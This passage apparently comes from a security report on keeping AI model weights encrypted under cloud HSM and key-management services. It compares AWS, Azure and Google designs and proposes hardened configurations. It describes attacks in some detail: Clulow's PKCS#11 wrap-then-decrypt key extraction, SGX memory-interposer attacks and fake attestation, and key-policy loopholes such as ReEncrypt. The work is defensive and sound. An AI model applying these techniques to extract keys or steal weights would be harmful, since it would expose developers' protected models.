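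The developer can create two kinds of account, which AWS's *cloudhsm cli user create* calls admin and crypto-user. Admins manage the other accounts. Crypto users generate, manage and use keys. The crypto user who creates a key owns it and can share it with others. For example, one crypto user could own the root key and share it with the account that the loading machines use.

The admin and crypto user roles are not fully separate, because an admin can give a crypto user a new password, log in as that user and unwrap a data key. CloudHSM addresses this with quorum approval. According to AWS, a cluster can require several people to approve creating or deleting users, changing passwords, and changing the quorum rules themselves. CloudHSM also offers quorum approval for crypto users' operations.

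AWS has its own account, the appliance user, on each HSM. AWS says that it uses this limited account to monitor the HSM, take encrypted backups and copy out audit logs, and that the account has no access to keys. Packt's *Appliance user*, from an older textbook, adds that the account synchronises the HSMs in a cluster and can't change passwords or add or remove users. The ban on changing passwords is essential, because without it AWS could get at the keys in the same way as a dishonest admin. An auditor should also ask AWS which devices can restore the daily backups and which credentials would unlock a restored copy.

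AWS also installs firmware on the HSMs, but they accept only firmware signed with a key that AWS says it does not have. An AWS employee who wanted to install a modified version would need help from someone who controls that key.

CloudHSM differs from AWS KMS most in its request path. An AWS KMS host has access to the unwrapped data key before passing it on. CloudHSM's client software instead connects directly to the HSM, and AWS says it can't see or intercept the traffic between them. The data key is then readable only in the HSM and on the developer's machine. The developer loses this advantage if they want other AWS services to use the root key, because those services can reach CloudHSM only through a custom key store, which puts AWS KMS back between the caller and the HSM.

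Azure Cloud HSM has a similar design. Microsoft's *FAQ about Azure Cloud HSM* describes a cluster of three Marvell HSMs inside the customer's private network. The customer controls the users, and Microsoft has an appliance-user account for monitoring, encrypted backups and logs. Other Azure services can't reach the cluster, so the developer has to encrypt the weights with its own software.

The customer also uploads a "partition owner certificate", which it can't change without deleting and recreating the cluster. The name suggests that Microsoft allocates partitions, but Microsoft doesn't say whether customers share boards. Marvell's boards have an optional feature that lets them accept encrypted connections that end in the HSM's firmware. A developer who wants the same protection for data keys that AWS claims for CloudHSM should ask Microsoft whether it has switched this feature on.

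### How Azure Managed HSM works without giving anyone the HSM's password

CloudHSM customers have to manage HSM accounts and passwords. Microsoft built Managed HSM to spare its customers that work without giving the passwords to its own staff. Microsoft's *Key sovereignty, availability, performance, and scalability in Managed HSM* explains that software generates the passwords and keeps them in Intel SGX enclaves, which are isolated regions of a processor that the machine's administrators can't look into.

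Each customer gets a pool of three HSM partitions on three servers in different racks. The servers belong to a dedicated Microsoft team and run no customer workloads, but each server's Marvell adapter can hold dozens of partitions. Microsoft owns the adapter, so Microsoft can create, resize and delete partitions and back them up in an encrypted form that it says it can't read.

When a customer orders a pool, Microsoft's control software chooses three servers and starts a copy of the service in an enclave on each. The copies then set up the pool as follows:

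1. Each enclave connects to a partition on its own server, wipes it, and creates accounts with random usernames and passwords. No person learns them.
2. One of the three copies acts as the primary. Its HSM generates a private key that establishes who owns the partitions, and the primary generates another key to encrypt the customer's data inside the service.
3. The other two copies contact the primary. Before sharing anything, the enclaves exchange attestations, which are signed by keys derived from secrets that Intel built into each processor. The attestations identify the code in the enclave and whose signature it carries. The primary then sends over the ownership key and the data encryption key.
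4. The three HSMs agree on a common wrapping key. The enclaves carry the messages between the HSMs but can't read them.
5. Each enclave encrypts its secrets and saves them to disk. Only code signed by the Managed HSM team, running on the same physical processor, can decrypt them.

When a loading machine later sends the pool a request to unwrap a data key, the machine's encrypted connection ends inside an enclave. The enclave checks the customer's access rules, logs in to the HSM partition, and returns the data key. Provider software still handles the readable data key, as in the shared services, but a server administrator can't inspect that software's memory by ordinary means.

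Repairs work in much the same way. If a server fails, the control software starts a new copy of the service on a healthy one. The new copy wipes a partition, proves to the primary what it is and receives the pool's secrets, as in step 3. A pool can recover from losing one or two copies without a Microsoft engineer handling a secret or the customer doing anything.

If all three copies are lost, Microsoft can't rebuild the pool, because the saved secrets are tied to the lost processors. To rebuild it, the customer needs its security domain, an encrypted file that contains the ownership key, the partition credentials, the HSMs' wrapping key and an initial backup. The customer must download this file before the pool goes into service.

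The file's encryption uses Shamir's secret sharing, which divides a key K among several people so that any k of them can recover it. The enclave picks a random polynomial whose constant term is K:

f(x) = K + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p), for a large prime p

Person i receives the share f(i). Any k shares determine the polynomial and therefore K, but k − 1 shares give no information about K. For example, if any two of three people should be able to recover the file, the polynomial is a line, f(x) = K + a₁x, and the first two people can compute K = 2f(1) − f(2). The customer supplies an RSA public key for each person, and the enclave encrypts that person's share with it. Microsoft never has the corresponding private keys.

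The developer has to guard the security domain as carefully as the root key, because a thief with that file and a quorum of the private keys could try to rebuild the pool elsewhere. The thief would need a later backup to get any root keys created after the initial backup.

Microsoft says this design gives the customer "full and exclusive control" over access to keys. That claim relies on two Microsoft systems outside the enclaves. The first is the Managed HSM team's code-signing key. Enclaves trust any code signed with this key, which lets Microsoft patch the service automatically. If someone signed and installed a malicious version, it could use the partition credentials. An auditor should therefore ask how many people must approve a release, as with changes to the HSMs in AWS KMS.

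The second is Entra ID, which authenticates callers to the enclave. The access rules are stored in the enclave, separate from Azure's general permission system, but they refer to Entra ID identities. The customer's Global Administrators in Entra ID can also change the rules, so an intruder who takes over one of those accounts could give a machine permission to unwrap data keys.

### Physical attacks on SGX

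Microsoft also claims that its staff can't reach customers' keys "even with physical access to the Managed HSM host machines and HSMs". The tamper response that FIPS 140-3 Level 3 requires supports this claim for the HSMs. The claim about the host machines depends on SGX, which researchers broke with physical attacks in 2025.

SGX encrypts an enclave's data before it leaves the processor for the memory chips. On server processors, this encryption is deterministic, so writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who can watch or manipulate the wires between processor and memory can exploit that.

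In October 2025, two teams published attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board inserted between a memory module and the motherboard. For WireTap, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University recorded encrypted memory traffic and used repetitions in it to recover the key that signs a server's SGX attestations. For Battering RAM, a team led from KU Leuven built an interposer for about $50 that silently redirects memory accesses, and used it to read and alter data in enclaves. Both attacks targeted machines with DDR4 memory. Later that month, the TEE.fail attack extended WireTap's approach to DDR5, the newer generation. Intel says its memory encryption isn't designed to stop such physical attacks.

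The researchers attacked their own machines, not Azure's. Applied to Managed HSM, though, the techniques suggest two ways to reach a data key.

The direct attack is to install an interposer in a server that hosts the developer's pool and try to read the enclave's memory. That memory contains the partition credentials and, briefly, every data key that the enclave returns to a caller. An attacker who could read it would get those data keys as they passed through, and could use the credentials to have the HSM unwrap others. The attacker wouldn't need the root key, which would remain in the HSM.

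The other way is to extract the attestation key from another SGX machine, perhaps one bought second-hand, without touching the developer's servers. The attacker could then use that key to sign a false statement that a program on a laptop is genuine Managed HSM code. If the primary copy accepted the statement, it would send the laptop the pool's ownership key, as it would to a real replacement.

AWS KMS uses quorum approval to guard against a similar fake-HSM attack, whereas Managed HSM repairs itself automatically and relies on Intel's hardware to identify new servers. The attacker would still have to reach the pool's internal network. Microsoft may also check that a new server is one of its own, although its published description doesn't mention this.

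Microsoft repeated the claim after the attacks appeared, in a July 2026 announcement titled *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview*. It states that no operator can read the keys, even one with physical access to the host, but does not discuss interposers. The claim is credible for administrators who work remotely through software. Protection against somebody with tools and time at the server depends on locked racks, staff supervision and control of the hardware supply chain, which Microsoft's auditors can check but a customer can't. A developer worried about such an attacker should ask Microsoft which memory its servers use and whether a pool would accept a valid attestation from a machine outside its data centres.

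### Google's customer quorum

Google's Single-tenant Cloud HSM runs on much of the same software as its shared service. A single-tenant instance is a cluster of partitions on several HSMs in one region. The main cryptographic change is that Google Cloud gives the instance a wrapping key that no other customer's partitions have. This key encrypts the developer's root key in place of the regional wrapping key, so a thief who extracted the regional key from a shared HSM couldn't decrypt that root key. But requests still pass through the same Google servers and permission check as in the shared service, so anyone who could get past the check there could also get past it here.

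The customer also decides whether Google may use the partitions at all. Bapat and Rad (2026) explain in *Introducing Single-tenant Cloud HSM to support more data encryption control* that the customer's administrators authorise Google to perform operations on the instance and can revoke that authorisation. The administrators hold what Google calls control keys, which sign approvals and don't encrypt anything. According to Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview*, customers generate these keys outside Google Cloud, so Google never has the private halves. Google recommends storing the keys on physical tokens.

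Google Cloud's *Create and manage a Single-tenant Cloud HSM instance* sets the minimum at three administrators, two of whom must approve each change. The required number must be smaller than the total, so that the group can survive the loss of a control key, and nobody can alter it once the instance is running. Every administrator has to sign when the group first registers its control keys. Later changes go through three stages:

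1. **Proposal.** One person proposes an operation, such as registering a new administrator. Google's system records the current state of the instance and issues a set of challenges. The proposal expires after 24 hours, and an instance can have only one active proposal at a time.
2. **Approval.** Administrators sign the challenges with their control keys. Someone uploads the signatures, and the system checks that there are enough valid ones.
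3. **Execution.** A person with permission to execute proposals carries out the operation before the 24 hours are up.

Google assigns a separate permission to each stage and advises customers not to give all three to one person. An intruder who takes over an administrator's Google account can't add an administrator or delete the instance without also obtaining enough control keys.

Creating a root key doesn't require a quorum of administrators, and using one requires only the same permissions as any other Cloud KMS key. The quorum protects the instance from takeover or deletion, but a thief with stolen credentials from a machine that loads the weights could still unwrap a data key.

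The administrators can disable the instance, which revokes Google's access to the partitions. Every root key in the instance then stops working until a quorum enables it again. Google also disables an instance automatically if the administrators fail to renew it on time. Disabling is useful mainly against Google itself, for instance if the developer learns that an attacker has broken into Cloud KMS. It takes 15 to 30 minutes after approval, plus the time needed to gather signatures, so an attacker who is already inside would probably have time to unwrap a data key.

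Bapat and Rad write that the hardware separates customers' keys from Google's operators. While the instance is enabled, this means operators can't read the root key. Google's service can still use the key, which it must do to answer requests.

### HSMs that the developer owns

A developer can go further and keep the root key in a device that the provider hosts but doesn't own. Google Cloud's *Bare Metal HSM* describes a service in which the customer buys and configures HSMs, ships them to a Google facility and manages them remotely. Google supplies the racks, power and network connection, and says it has no logical access to the devices. A related service, Bare Metal Rack HSM, is meant for deployments of 100 or more HSMs and allows escorted visits.

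Google's Bare Metal HSM is the only product in the table that guarantees the developer a whole device, but the developer has to patch the firmware and deal with the manufacturer when something breaks. The developer can't visit the HSMs, so Google's technicians do any manual work on them. Physical security therefore depends on the facility and on the HSM's own tamper response. Google requires a contract of at least 12 months and offers the service only to customers with specific business and technical needs.

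The other option is an external key store, in which the cloud's key service forwards requests to an HSM outside the provider's data centres. AWS KMS has offered one since 2022, and Google's version is Cloud External Key Manager. Microsoft added the feature to Managed HSM in a July 2026 preview.

In the Azure version, the customer runs a proxy, a program that receives requests from Managed HSM and passes them to the customer's HSM. Managed HSM and the proxy authenticate each other and encrypt the connection. When a storage service needs a data key, it sends a request to Managed HSM, which forwards the encrypted data key to the proxy and returns the result. The root key never enters Microsoft's infrastructure, and the customer can halt every operation by disconnecting its HSM. If the proxy fails, nothing can decrypt the data keys, and Microsoft's availability commitment extends only to the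 point where Managed HSM calls the proxy.

Microsoft advises customers to use the feature only when a law or contract requires keys to stay outside the cloud, and says it isn't meant to increase baseline security. This advice suits Microsoft commercially, but it also makes technical sense for model weights. The feature, which is in preview, is for Azure services that encrypt stored data on the customer's behalf, and a thief who controlled such a service could read the weights no matter where the root key was kept.

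Before AWS KMS sends a data key to the customer's external HSM for encryption, it encrypts the data key under a key in its own HSMs. The external HSM therefore never receives an unencrypted data key, and a thief who broke into it would still need AWS KMS to decrypt the data key. A developer considering the Azure preview should ask whether Managed HSM adds a similar layer, particularly if another company will run the external HSM.

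### When a government orders the provider to produce keys

A cloud provider has to obey the courts of the countries where it operates. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, for instance, US authorities can require a US provider to hand over data in its possession, custody or control, even data it stores abroad.

An order for the root key would usually fail, because a correctly configured HSM won't release it in readable form. But decrypting the weights takes only one unwrapped data key, and the provider may already store both the encrypted files and the encrypted data key. The weights' exposure therefore depends on how much the provider would have to do to unwrap that data key without the developer's help.

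To comply with a legal order for access, the provider of a multi-tenant service would have to bypass its own permission check. The same is true of Google's single-tenant service while the instance is enabled. The developer can block Google's access by disabling the instance, but only if it knows about the order, and some orders forbid the provider to tell the customer.

Microsoft would have to do something more conspicuous to unwrap a data key in Managed HSM. It could sign and install an altered version of the enclave code, or have Entra ID authenticate an unauthorised person as an authorised user. Microsoft appears technically able to do both, but it is less clear whether a court can force a company to write and sign such software. In 2016, the US government obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help it unlock an iPhone. Apple contested the order, and the government dropped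 the case after getting into the phone another way, so no higher court settled the question.

In AWS CloudHSM and Azure Cloud HSM, the provider's account can't use the developer's keys. To use them, the provider would need a crypto user's password. But the machines that load the weights also need that password, and if they run in the same cloud, an order could direct the provider to copy it from their disks or memory.

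With an external or customer-owned HSM, the provider has no root key to use. With an external key store, the provider could still send the developer's HSM an unwrap request that looks like any other. The developer would notice only if it compared the HSM's log with its own record of model loads, or required approval for each load. A government could also serve an order on the developer, or on the company that hosts the external HSM, if either is within its jurisdiction.

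If the weights run in the provider's own data centres, an order might not need to involve keys. The provider could copy the decrypted weights from a running machine's memory, unless the machine uses confidential computing to prevent the provider from reading that memory.

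## Configuring a dedicated HSM so that keys cannot be extracted

AWS CloudHSM and Azure Cloud HSM let a developer's software send commands directly to the HSM. Some of those commands export keys, which customers of AWS KMS and similar services cannot do. On a dedicated HSM, the developer's settings therefore determine whether the root key can leave the device. If those settings are wrong, an intruder on a machine that loads the weights might export the root key through that machine's ordinary account, without attacking the hardware.

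### PKCS#11 and its key attributes

The most popular standard interface to HSMs is PKCS#11, which dates from 1995 and which the standards body OASIS has maintained since 2012. AWS supports it on CloudHSM, along with interfaces for Java, OpenSSL and Windows. Programs refer to a key by its handle, a reference that reveals nothing about the key itself. Each handle has attributes, mostly on-off switches, that determine what the HSM will do with the key:

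- **sensitive**: programs can't read the key's value directly
- **extractable**: programs can export the key in encrypted form
- **encrypt** and **decrypt**: the key can encrypt or decrypt data that a program supplies
- **wrap** and **unwrap**: the key can encrypt other keys for export, or decrypt them for import

"Unwrap" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, because the PKCS#11 unwrap command keeps the decrypted key inside the HSM and returns only a handle. A machine that loads weights needs the data key in its own memory, so it sends the encrypted data key to the HSM as ordinary data and uses the decrypt command instead.

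The standard has two kinds of user. Normal users create and use keys, while a security officer creates users and does other administrative work. On CloudHSM, these are the crypto users and the admins.

### Why a "sensitive" key can still get out

Suppose that the root key r is both sensitive and extractable, and that an intruder can log in as its owner. The intruder creates another key, k, with the wrap and decrypt attributes both on, and then sends two commands:

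- c = Wrap(k, r)
- r = Decrypt(k, c)

The HSM carries out the wrap command because r is extractable and the output c is encrypted. When it receives the decrypt command, it cannot detect that c contains a key, so it returns r like any other decrypted data. The sensitive attribute only prevents reading r directly, which the intruder never tried to do.

Jolyon Clulow published this attack in 2003. Focardi and Luccio (2021) report in *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud* that the standard still gave no guidance on preventing it 18 years later. According to the standard's 2014 usage guide, such attacks can't compromise sensitive keys because "a key that is sensitive will always remain sensitive". The key does keep its sensitive attribute, but the attack works without changing that attribute.

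Preventing a key from having both wrap and decrypt on at the same time isn't enough, because a program could turn wrap on, export r, turn wrap off and then turn decrypt on. Even an HSM that recorded each handle's past attributes could miss the conflict, because the same key can exist under several handles. Someone could import a key twice, perhaps into two different HSMs, and use one copy to wrap and the other to decrypt. In another version of the attack, the intruder uses encrypt and unwrap to insert a key of their choosing into the HSM, then exports r under that known key.

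A tool that Bortolozzo, Focardi and two co-authors built in 2010 used these attacks to extract sensitive keys from real devices. Researchers have proposed a more thorough fix that exports a key's attributes with it and restores them on import, but OASIS had not adopted it by 2021.

### The five rules

A company with an HSM on its own premises can have the dangerous commands disabled, but cloud HSM customers usually have to use the standard interface unchanged. Focardi and Luccio therefore looked for a way to use all of PKCS#11 safely. They assume that an intruder has broken into a production application and can send any command that its account permits. They don't try to stop the intruder from decrypting whatever the application could decrypt. They aim to prevent any key that would let somebody reproduce the HSM's functions from leaving it in readable form.

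Their solution builds on an attribute called wrap-with-trusted. If this attribute is on, the HSM will export a key only under a wrapping key that the security officer has marked as trusted. Nobody can turn the attribute off again. But it only helps if the trusted keys deserve the name, and the standard doesn't explain how to create or manage them. Focardi and Luccio divide the work among three roles:

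- Normal users are the accounts that production applications log in with, and they can use every command.
- Key managers create and look after the wrapping keys. To the HSM they are ordinary users, but no production application has their credentials.
- The security officer marks wrapping keys as trusted and also stays out of production.

The arrangement requires an HSM that lets users share keys but lets only a key's owner change its attributes (apart from "trusted", which belongs to the security officer). Five rules then apply:

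1. Every sensitive key must have wrap-with-trusted on, or extractable off, from the moment of its creation.
2. The security officer marks a key as trusted only if a key manager generated it for that purpose.
3. Those wrapping keys may wrap and unwrap, but never encrypt or decrypt data. This blocks Clulow's attack.
4. They must be non-extractable. Otherwise, someone could export a wrapping key and import it again with decrypt on.
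5. The key manager must generate them inside the HSM. An imported key might be one that the intruder knows, or might exist elsewhere with conflicting attributes.

The fourth rule has a cost, because it rules out a hierarchy in which one trusted key wraps another.

### What the proof covers

Focardi and Luccio checked the rules with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. If it finishes without finding one, it has proved that none exists in the model. The proof covers any number of users, keys and sessions. It shows that trusted keys, keys created with wrap-with-trusted on, and keys created as non-extractable all remain secret from an intruder who controls every normal user. It took about a minute and a half on a 2018 laptop.

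The model simplifies PKCS#11 by giving the intruder more power than a real one would have. If a key has encrypt or decrypt enabled, the model gives the intruder a hash of the key instead of simulating each operation. It defines all encryption in terms of these hashes, so the intruder can do everything the key allows without the model counting the key itself as stolen. The model also treats any extractable key without wrap-with-trusted as already compromised. These simplifications don't weaken the result, because rules that hold against the stronger intruder also hold against a weaker one.

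The model includes symmetric encryption and key wrapping, but not public-key operations or commands that derive one key from another. It also assumes that the security officer and key managers follow the rules and keep their credentials safe, and that the HSM's firmware does what the standard requires. No attribute settings would protect keys against firmware flaws like those that Bédrune and Campana exploited.

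### AWS and Microsoft defaults today

In 2021, Focardi and Luccio found that AWS CloudHSM was the only cloud service whose documentation suggested trusted wrapping, and that its key-sharing system was sufficient for their rules. AWS stopped supporting the older command-line tools on 1 January 2025, so the commands in the 2021 paper need updating. The owner of a key now uses "key share" and "key unshare" to control which other crypto users have access to it.

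The underlying weakness remains, because key owners can still change what a key does. AWS lists encrypt, decrypt, wrap and unwrap among the attributes that can change after a key is created. (HSMs from Thales, another manufacturer, are usually configured to fix these attributes permanently.) On AWS, only the security officer can change "trusted", and "wrap-with-trusted" cannot be turned off once it is on. "Extractable" is not on AWS's list, so the developer has to set it correctly when creating the key.

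AWS's rules on sharing might now be stricter than Focardi and Luccio's configuration assumes. They expected key managers to share trusted keys with applications for wrapping. In a more recent post on changing passwords, AWS says that a user who receives a shared key can only encrypt, decrypt, sign, verify and compute HMACs (a kind of authentication code) with it, and can't export, wrap, modify, delete or derive. But AWS's *How do I share keys with others users*, written for the older tools, says that sharing includes permission to wrap and unwrap. A developer who needs trusted wrapping should test which is true of the current software. Loading weights requires only decrypt, which both allow.

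The older article also describes how to let one user wrap with a key and another unwrap with it, by exporting the key and importing it twice with different attributes. Doing this with a trusted key would break rules 4 and 5, so an auditor who finds duplicate keys on a cluster should ask where they came from.

AWS also recommends "unwrap templates", which limit how a key can be used after it is imported under a trusted key. Focardi and Luccio say these templates give a false sense of security because the key's attributes can be changed later. Their criticism still applies to the wrap and decrypt attributes, but an imported key that the template makes non-extractable should stay non-extractable.

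Azure Cloud HSM needs even more care, because keys there are extractable by default. Microsoft warns that, without trusted wrapping, anyone with access to an application that uses such a key can export it in plaintext. The defaults depend on the interface:

| Interface to Azure Cloud HSM | Can it create a non-extractable key? | Extractable by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's command-line tool | Yes | Yes |
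| PKCS#11 | Yes | Yes, with wrap-with-trusted off |
| Windows (CNG/KSP) | No | Yes |
| OpenSSL | No | Yes |
| Java | Yes | No |

Microsoft's documentation gives two contradictory defaults for wrap-with-trusted on every interface except PKCS#11, so its advice to create keys with the command-line tool and then read back their attributes is sound.

Defaults on CloudHSM also vary. AWS's PKCS#11 library follows the standard, which leaves wrap-with-trusted off by default. The Java interface originally permitted most actions by default, and AWS later added an extension for setting stricter values. On either service, it is safest to set every attribute explicitly.

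### Setting up one root key for weights

A developer with one root key doesn't need trusted wrapping. The root key can be non-extractable from the start, which satisfies the first rule, and the other four apply only to wrapping keys. Cloud HSMs synchronise keys across a cluster by means outside PKCS#11, so a non-extractable key can still be held on several devices. It can't move to another provider, but the developer can create a new root key there and re-encrypt the data keys under it.

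On AWS CloudHSM, the setup could go as follows:

1. An admin creates two crypto users, one to own the root key and one for the machines that load the weights. The developer also turns on quorum approval for password changes.
2. Two named employees log in as the owner from a management machine, and generate a 256-bit AES key inside the HSM with the attributes in the table below.
3. They read the attributes back from the HSM before anyone encrypts a data key with the new root key.
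4. They share the root key with the loading account, then store the owner's credentials offline.
5. Using a test key with the same attributes, someone logs in as the loading account and tries to export the key, change its attributes and delete it. All three attempts should fail, and decrypting a test data key should succeed.

| Attribute | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Token | On | Keeps the key after the session ends |
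| Sensitive | On | Blocks direct reading |
| Extractable | Off | Blocks export under any wrapping key |
| Encrypt, decrypt | On | The HSM handles data keys as ordinary data |
| Wrap, unwrap | Off | The root key has no need to export or import other keys |
| Derive, sign, verify | Off | Loading weights doesn't require them |
| Trusted | Off | The root key isn't a wrapping key |

Extractable is the most important setting in the table because it protects the root key even from someone who steals the owner's password. Focardi and Luccio's proof covers non-extractable keys that normal users create, and the owner is a normal user in their terms. The thief could still delete the root key, share it with another account, or turn on its wrap attribute and use it to extract less well-protected keys. The separate owner account is meant to prevent those actions.

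The loading account can encrypt as well as decrypt, because a key's attributes apply to everyone who shares it. To separate the two operations, as Azure Key Vault does, the developer can instead use an RSA key pair and give the private key the same settings, with decrypt as its only permitted operation. Symmetric keys have the advantage that the proof covers them.

An auditor should inspect the HSM itself, not just the script that created the key. PKCS#11 defines three read-only attributes that record a key's history: "local" means the HSM generated the key, "always sensitive" means the sensitive attribute has never been off, and "never extractable" means the extractable attribute has never been on. The last is important because making a key non-extractable does not affect copies exported earlier. The auditor should also list the crypto users with access to the root key, find out who holds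 the owner's credentials, and check that no production machine has them.

On Azure Cloud HSM, the developer should create the key with the command-line tool or PKCS#11, and confirm that a non-owner can't change its attributes. Microsoft says that non-extractable keys can still leave the HSM as "masked objects". An auditor should ask what these objects contain and which devices can restore them.

### Services with a narrower interface

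AWS KMS, Google Cloud KMS and Azure Managed HSM avoid Clulow's attack because they have no command that, like PKCS#11 wrapping, encrypts one root key under another and returns the result. Their encryption commands accept bytes that the caller supplies, so a caller can encrypt a root key only if they already have it.

| Service | Can a customer's command export the root key? |
|---|---|
| AWS CloudHSM | Yes, if the root key is extractable |
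| Azure Cloud HSM | Yes, if the root key is extractable, which is the usual default |
| AWS KMS | No |
| Google Cloud KMS, shared or single-tenant | No |
| Azure Managed HSM | Only if the customer made the key exportable and attached a release policy |

Managed services, including shared ones, have an advantage in their default settings. A developer who keeps the defaults in AWS KMS gets a root key that its own staff can't export, whereas keeping the defaults in Azure Cloud HSM could leave the key exposed. With any of these services, if the developer generates the key elsewhere and imports it, the original copy is outside the service's control.

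A developer can also use AWS KMS's narrower interface with dedicated hardware. With a custom key store, AWS KMS generates the root key as non-extractable in the developer's own CloudHSM cluster. Applications then use AWS KMS commands and need no HSM password. However, the data key passes through AWS KMS's hosts, as it does with the shared service, and the developer still has to guard the cluster's admin and crypto user accounts.

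### Using a key and copying it

Stopping an intruder from copying the root key is worthwhile even if the intruder controls the loading account and so needs only one decrypted data key to read a checkpoint. Focardi and Luccio give the example of an organisation that issues website certificates. An intruder with temporary access to its HSM can sign false certificates, which the organisation can later revoke. If the intruder copies the signing key, the organisation has to revoke the key and every genuine certificate along with it.

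The analogy isn't perfect, because nobody can revoke a stolen set of weights, but the difference still matters for checkpoints the intruder hasn't yet decrypted. Suppose a developer has 40 checkpoints, each with its own data key under r, and an intruder submits three of the encrypted data keys before the developer shuts the account down. The developer needs to re-encrypt only those three checkpoints, because the other 37 and any future ones remain safe.

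If the intruder had copied the root key r, all 40 checkpoints would be at risk, along with every later one until the developer replaced the key. The intruder could decrypt the data keys on a laptop, without sending the HSM any requests that someone could block or log. A leak of encrypted files from storage would then be as bad as a leak of readable ones if the encrypted data keys were stored beside them.

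How much the developer benefits depends on how quickly it notices the intruder, since 40 decryption requests take very little time. It also needs a reliable record of those requests. CloudHSM sends its device logs to CloudWatch Logs, not to CloudTrail, where AWS customers normally look for a history of commands. The developer should confirm whether the device logs record every decryption or only logins and changes to keys and users. If they omit decryptions, the developer may not be able to tell which three checkpoints the intruder opened and would have to re-encrypt all 40. A log written by the loading software isn't a substitute, because an intruder with the password can bypass that software.

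AWS advises customers to determine how many keys and open sessions a cluster normally has and to set alarms for deviations from those numbers. These alarms could reveal an extraction attempt as well as misuse of the loading account, because the intruder may have to create a new wrapping key.

The developer should also rehearse shutting off the loading account. On CloudHSM, nobody can change a crypto user's password while that user has an active session, so the developer can't lock out a connected intruder just by changing the password. It has to end the account's connections first, for instance by blocking the machines' network access to the cluster. A second loading account, with access to the same root key but a different password, would let clean machines resume work while the developer investigates.

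## Restricting key release to approved weight-loading machines

Even a correctly configured HSM will unwrap a data key for anyone who logs in with the loading account's credentials. Some key services can also require a machine to prove what software it is running before it receives the data key. The proof is an attestation, a statement signed by hardware that the machine's administrators don't control.

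A dedicated HSM doesn't protect against stolen credentials like those in the Capital One case. If the key service requires attestation, an intruder can't use such credentials from a laptop, because the laptop can't produce the required signed statement.

### From measurement to data key

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, describes a reference design for loading weights this way. A small loading program runs in a confidential enclave. Programs on the host fetch the encrypted weights and relay the enclave's messages, but can't read its memory. The loading program has no built-in keys, because anyone with a copy of it could extract them.

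With r for the root key, d for the data key and e for the encrypted data key, a load goes as follows:

1. As the enclave starts, the hardware measures its code by computing cryptographic hashes. A security chip called a trusted platform module (TPM) does this cumulatively. For each component c, it replaces the current value h with H(h ‖ H(c)), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. A change to any component therefore changes the final value.
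2. The enclave generates a temporary key pair and keeps the private key in its own memory.
3. The hardware signs a document that contains the measurements and the public key, p.
4. The enclave opens an encrypted connection to the key service and sends the signed document along with e.
5. The key service verifies the signature and compares the measurements with the developer's policy. If they match, the HSM computes d = Decrypt(r, e).
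6. The service returns Encrypt(p, d). Only the enclave has the private key, so only the enclave can recover d and decrypt the weights.

According to AWS, AWS KMS accepts attestation documents from two sources, Nitro enclaves and NitroTPM. A Nitro enclave is an isolated virtual machine that takes some of the processor cores and memory of a larger one. NitroTPM attests a whole virtual machine, which AWS calls an instance. The requesting machine still needs ordinary AWS credentials, and it sends the document in the request's Recipient field. AWS KMS then leaves the usual plaintext field of its reply empty and returns the encrypted result in another field. Customers can't sign the document with their own certificate.

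The public key in the attestation document protects the data key on its way to the enclave, but that protection may not begin inside the HSM. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, suggests that AWS KMS probably encrypts the data key with that public key outside the HSM. If so, an AWS insider who controlled one of the KMS hosts could in theory read the data key even when the customer requires attestation.

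### Key policies that defeat the attestation check

AWS KMS enforces attestation only if the root key's policy requires it. Trail of Bits gives an example of a policy that appears to require attestation but doesn't. One statement lets a particular role decrypt if its enclave has the right measurement. Another, which looks as if it applies only to the account's root user, gives the whole account full access to the key. Any other role in the account that has permission to use KMS keys can then decrypt without an enclave, because AWS allows a request that satisfies either statement.

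The second statement is easy to leave in by accident because AWS's default key policy also gives the account full access. Excluding Decrypt from that general permission, as AWS suggests, isn't enough to protect weights. The remaining permissions include ReEncrypt, which decrypts a data key inside AWS KMS and encrypts it again under another root key. ReEncrypt doesn't support attestation, so an intruder with that permission could re-encrypt the data key under their own root key and then decrypt it. The developer should instead list the few administrative actions that the account needs.

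The developer must also choose which enclave measurement the key policy requires. AWS calls these measurements platform configuration registers, or PCRs. PCR0 identifies the exact enclave image, so every new version of the loading program needs a change to the key policy. PCR8 identifies the certificate that signed the image, which lets the developer release new versions without changing the policy. But old versions carry the same signature, so an intruder could start one that has a security flaw, exploit the flaw and obtain the data key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. PCR0 seems the better choice for a weight loader, because the program rarely changes. Trail of Bits also recommends PCR3, which records the role of the host instance and makes it harder to run the approved enclave on an attacker's own machine.

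Whoever can edit the policy can remove all these conditions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an intruder who takes over an administrator's AWS account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, and grants themselves permission to decrypt with the root key. The developer can block this by denying everyone permission to change the policy, but then needs a new root key whenever the loading program changes. Even then, AWS Support can restore access to a key that nobody can manage. Trail of Bits doesn't know how AWS authenticates such requests, and thinks AWS is unlikely to check whether enclaves depend on the key.

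### Azure exports the root key itself

Azure Key Vault Premium and Azure Managed HSM offer what Microsoft calls secure key release. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* describes releasing the HSM-protected key itself to the attested machine, whereas AWS KMS keeps the root key in its HSMs and releases one data key. The developer has to make the Azure key exportable when creating it and attach a release policy.

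The loading machine first sends its evidence to an attestation service, normally Microsoft's own, which issues a signed token. The token lists claims about the machine, such as its enclave type and the publisher and version of its software, and includes a public RSA key that the machine controls. According to Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar*, the key service checks the claims against the release policy and encrypts the exported key to that public key. Microsoft says that on a confidential virtual machine, which is isolated as a whole from its host, the public key belongs to a temporary key pair in the machine's TPM.

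Exporting the root key removes some of the protection that non-extractable keys give. If one exportable root key protects 40 checkpoints, an intruder who breaks into the enclave of a machine loading any one of them can unwrap all 40 data keys. An intruder who copied the root key out of a badly configured CloudHSM could do the same.

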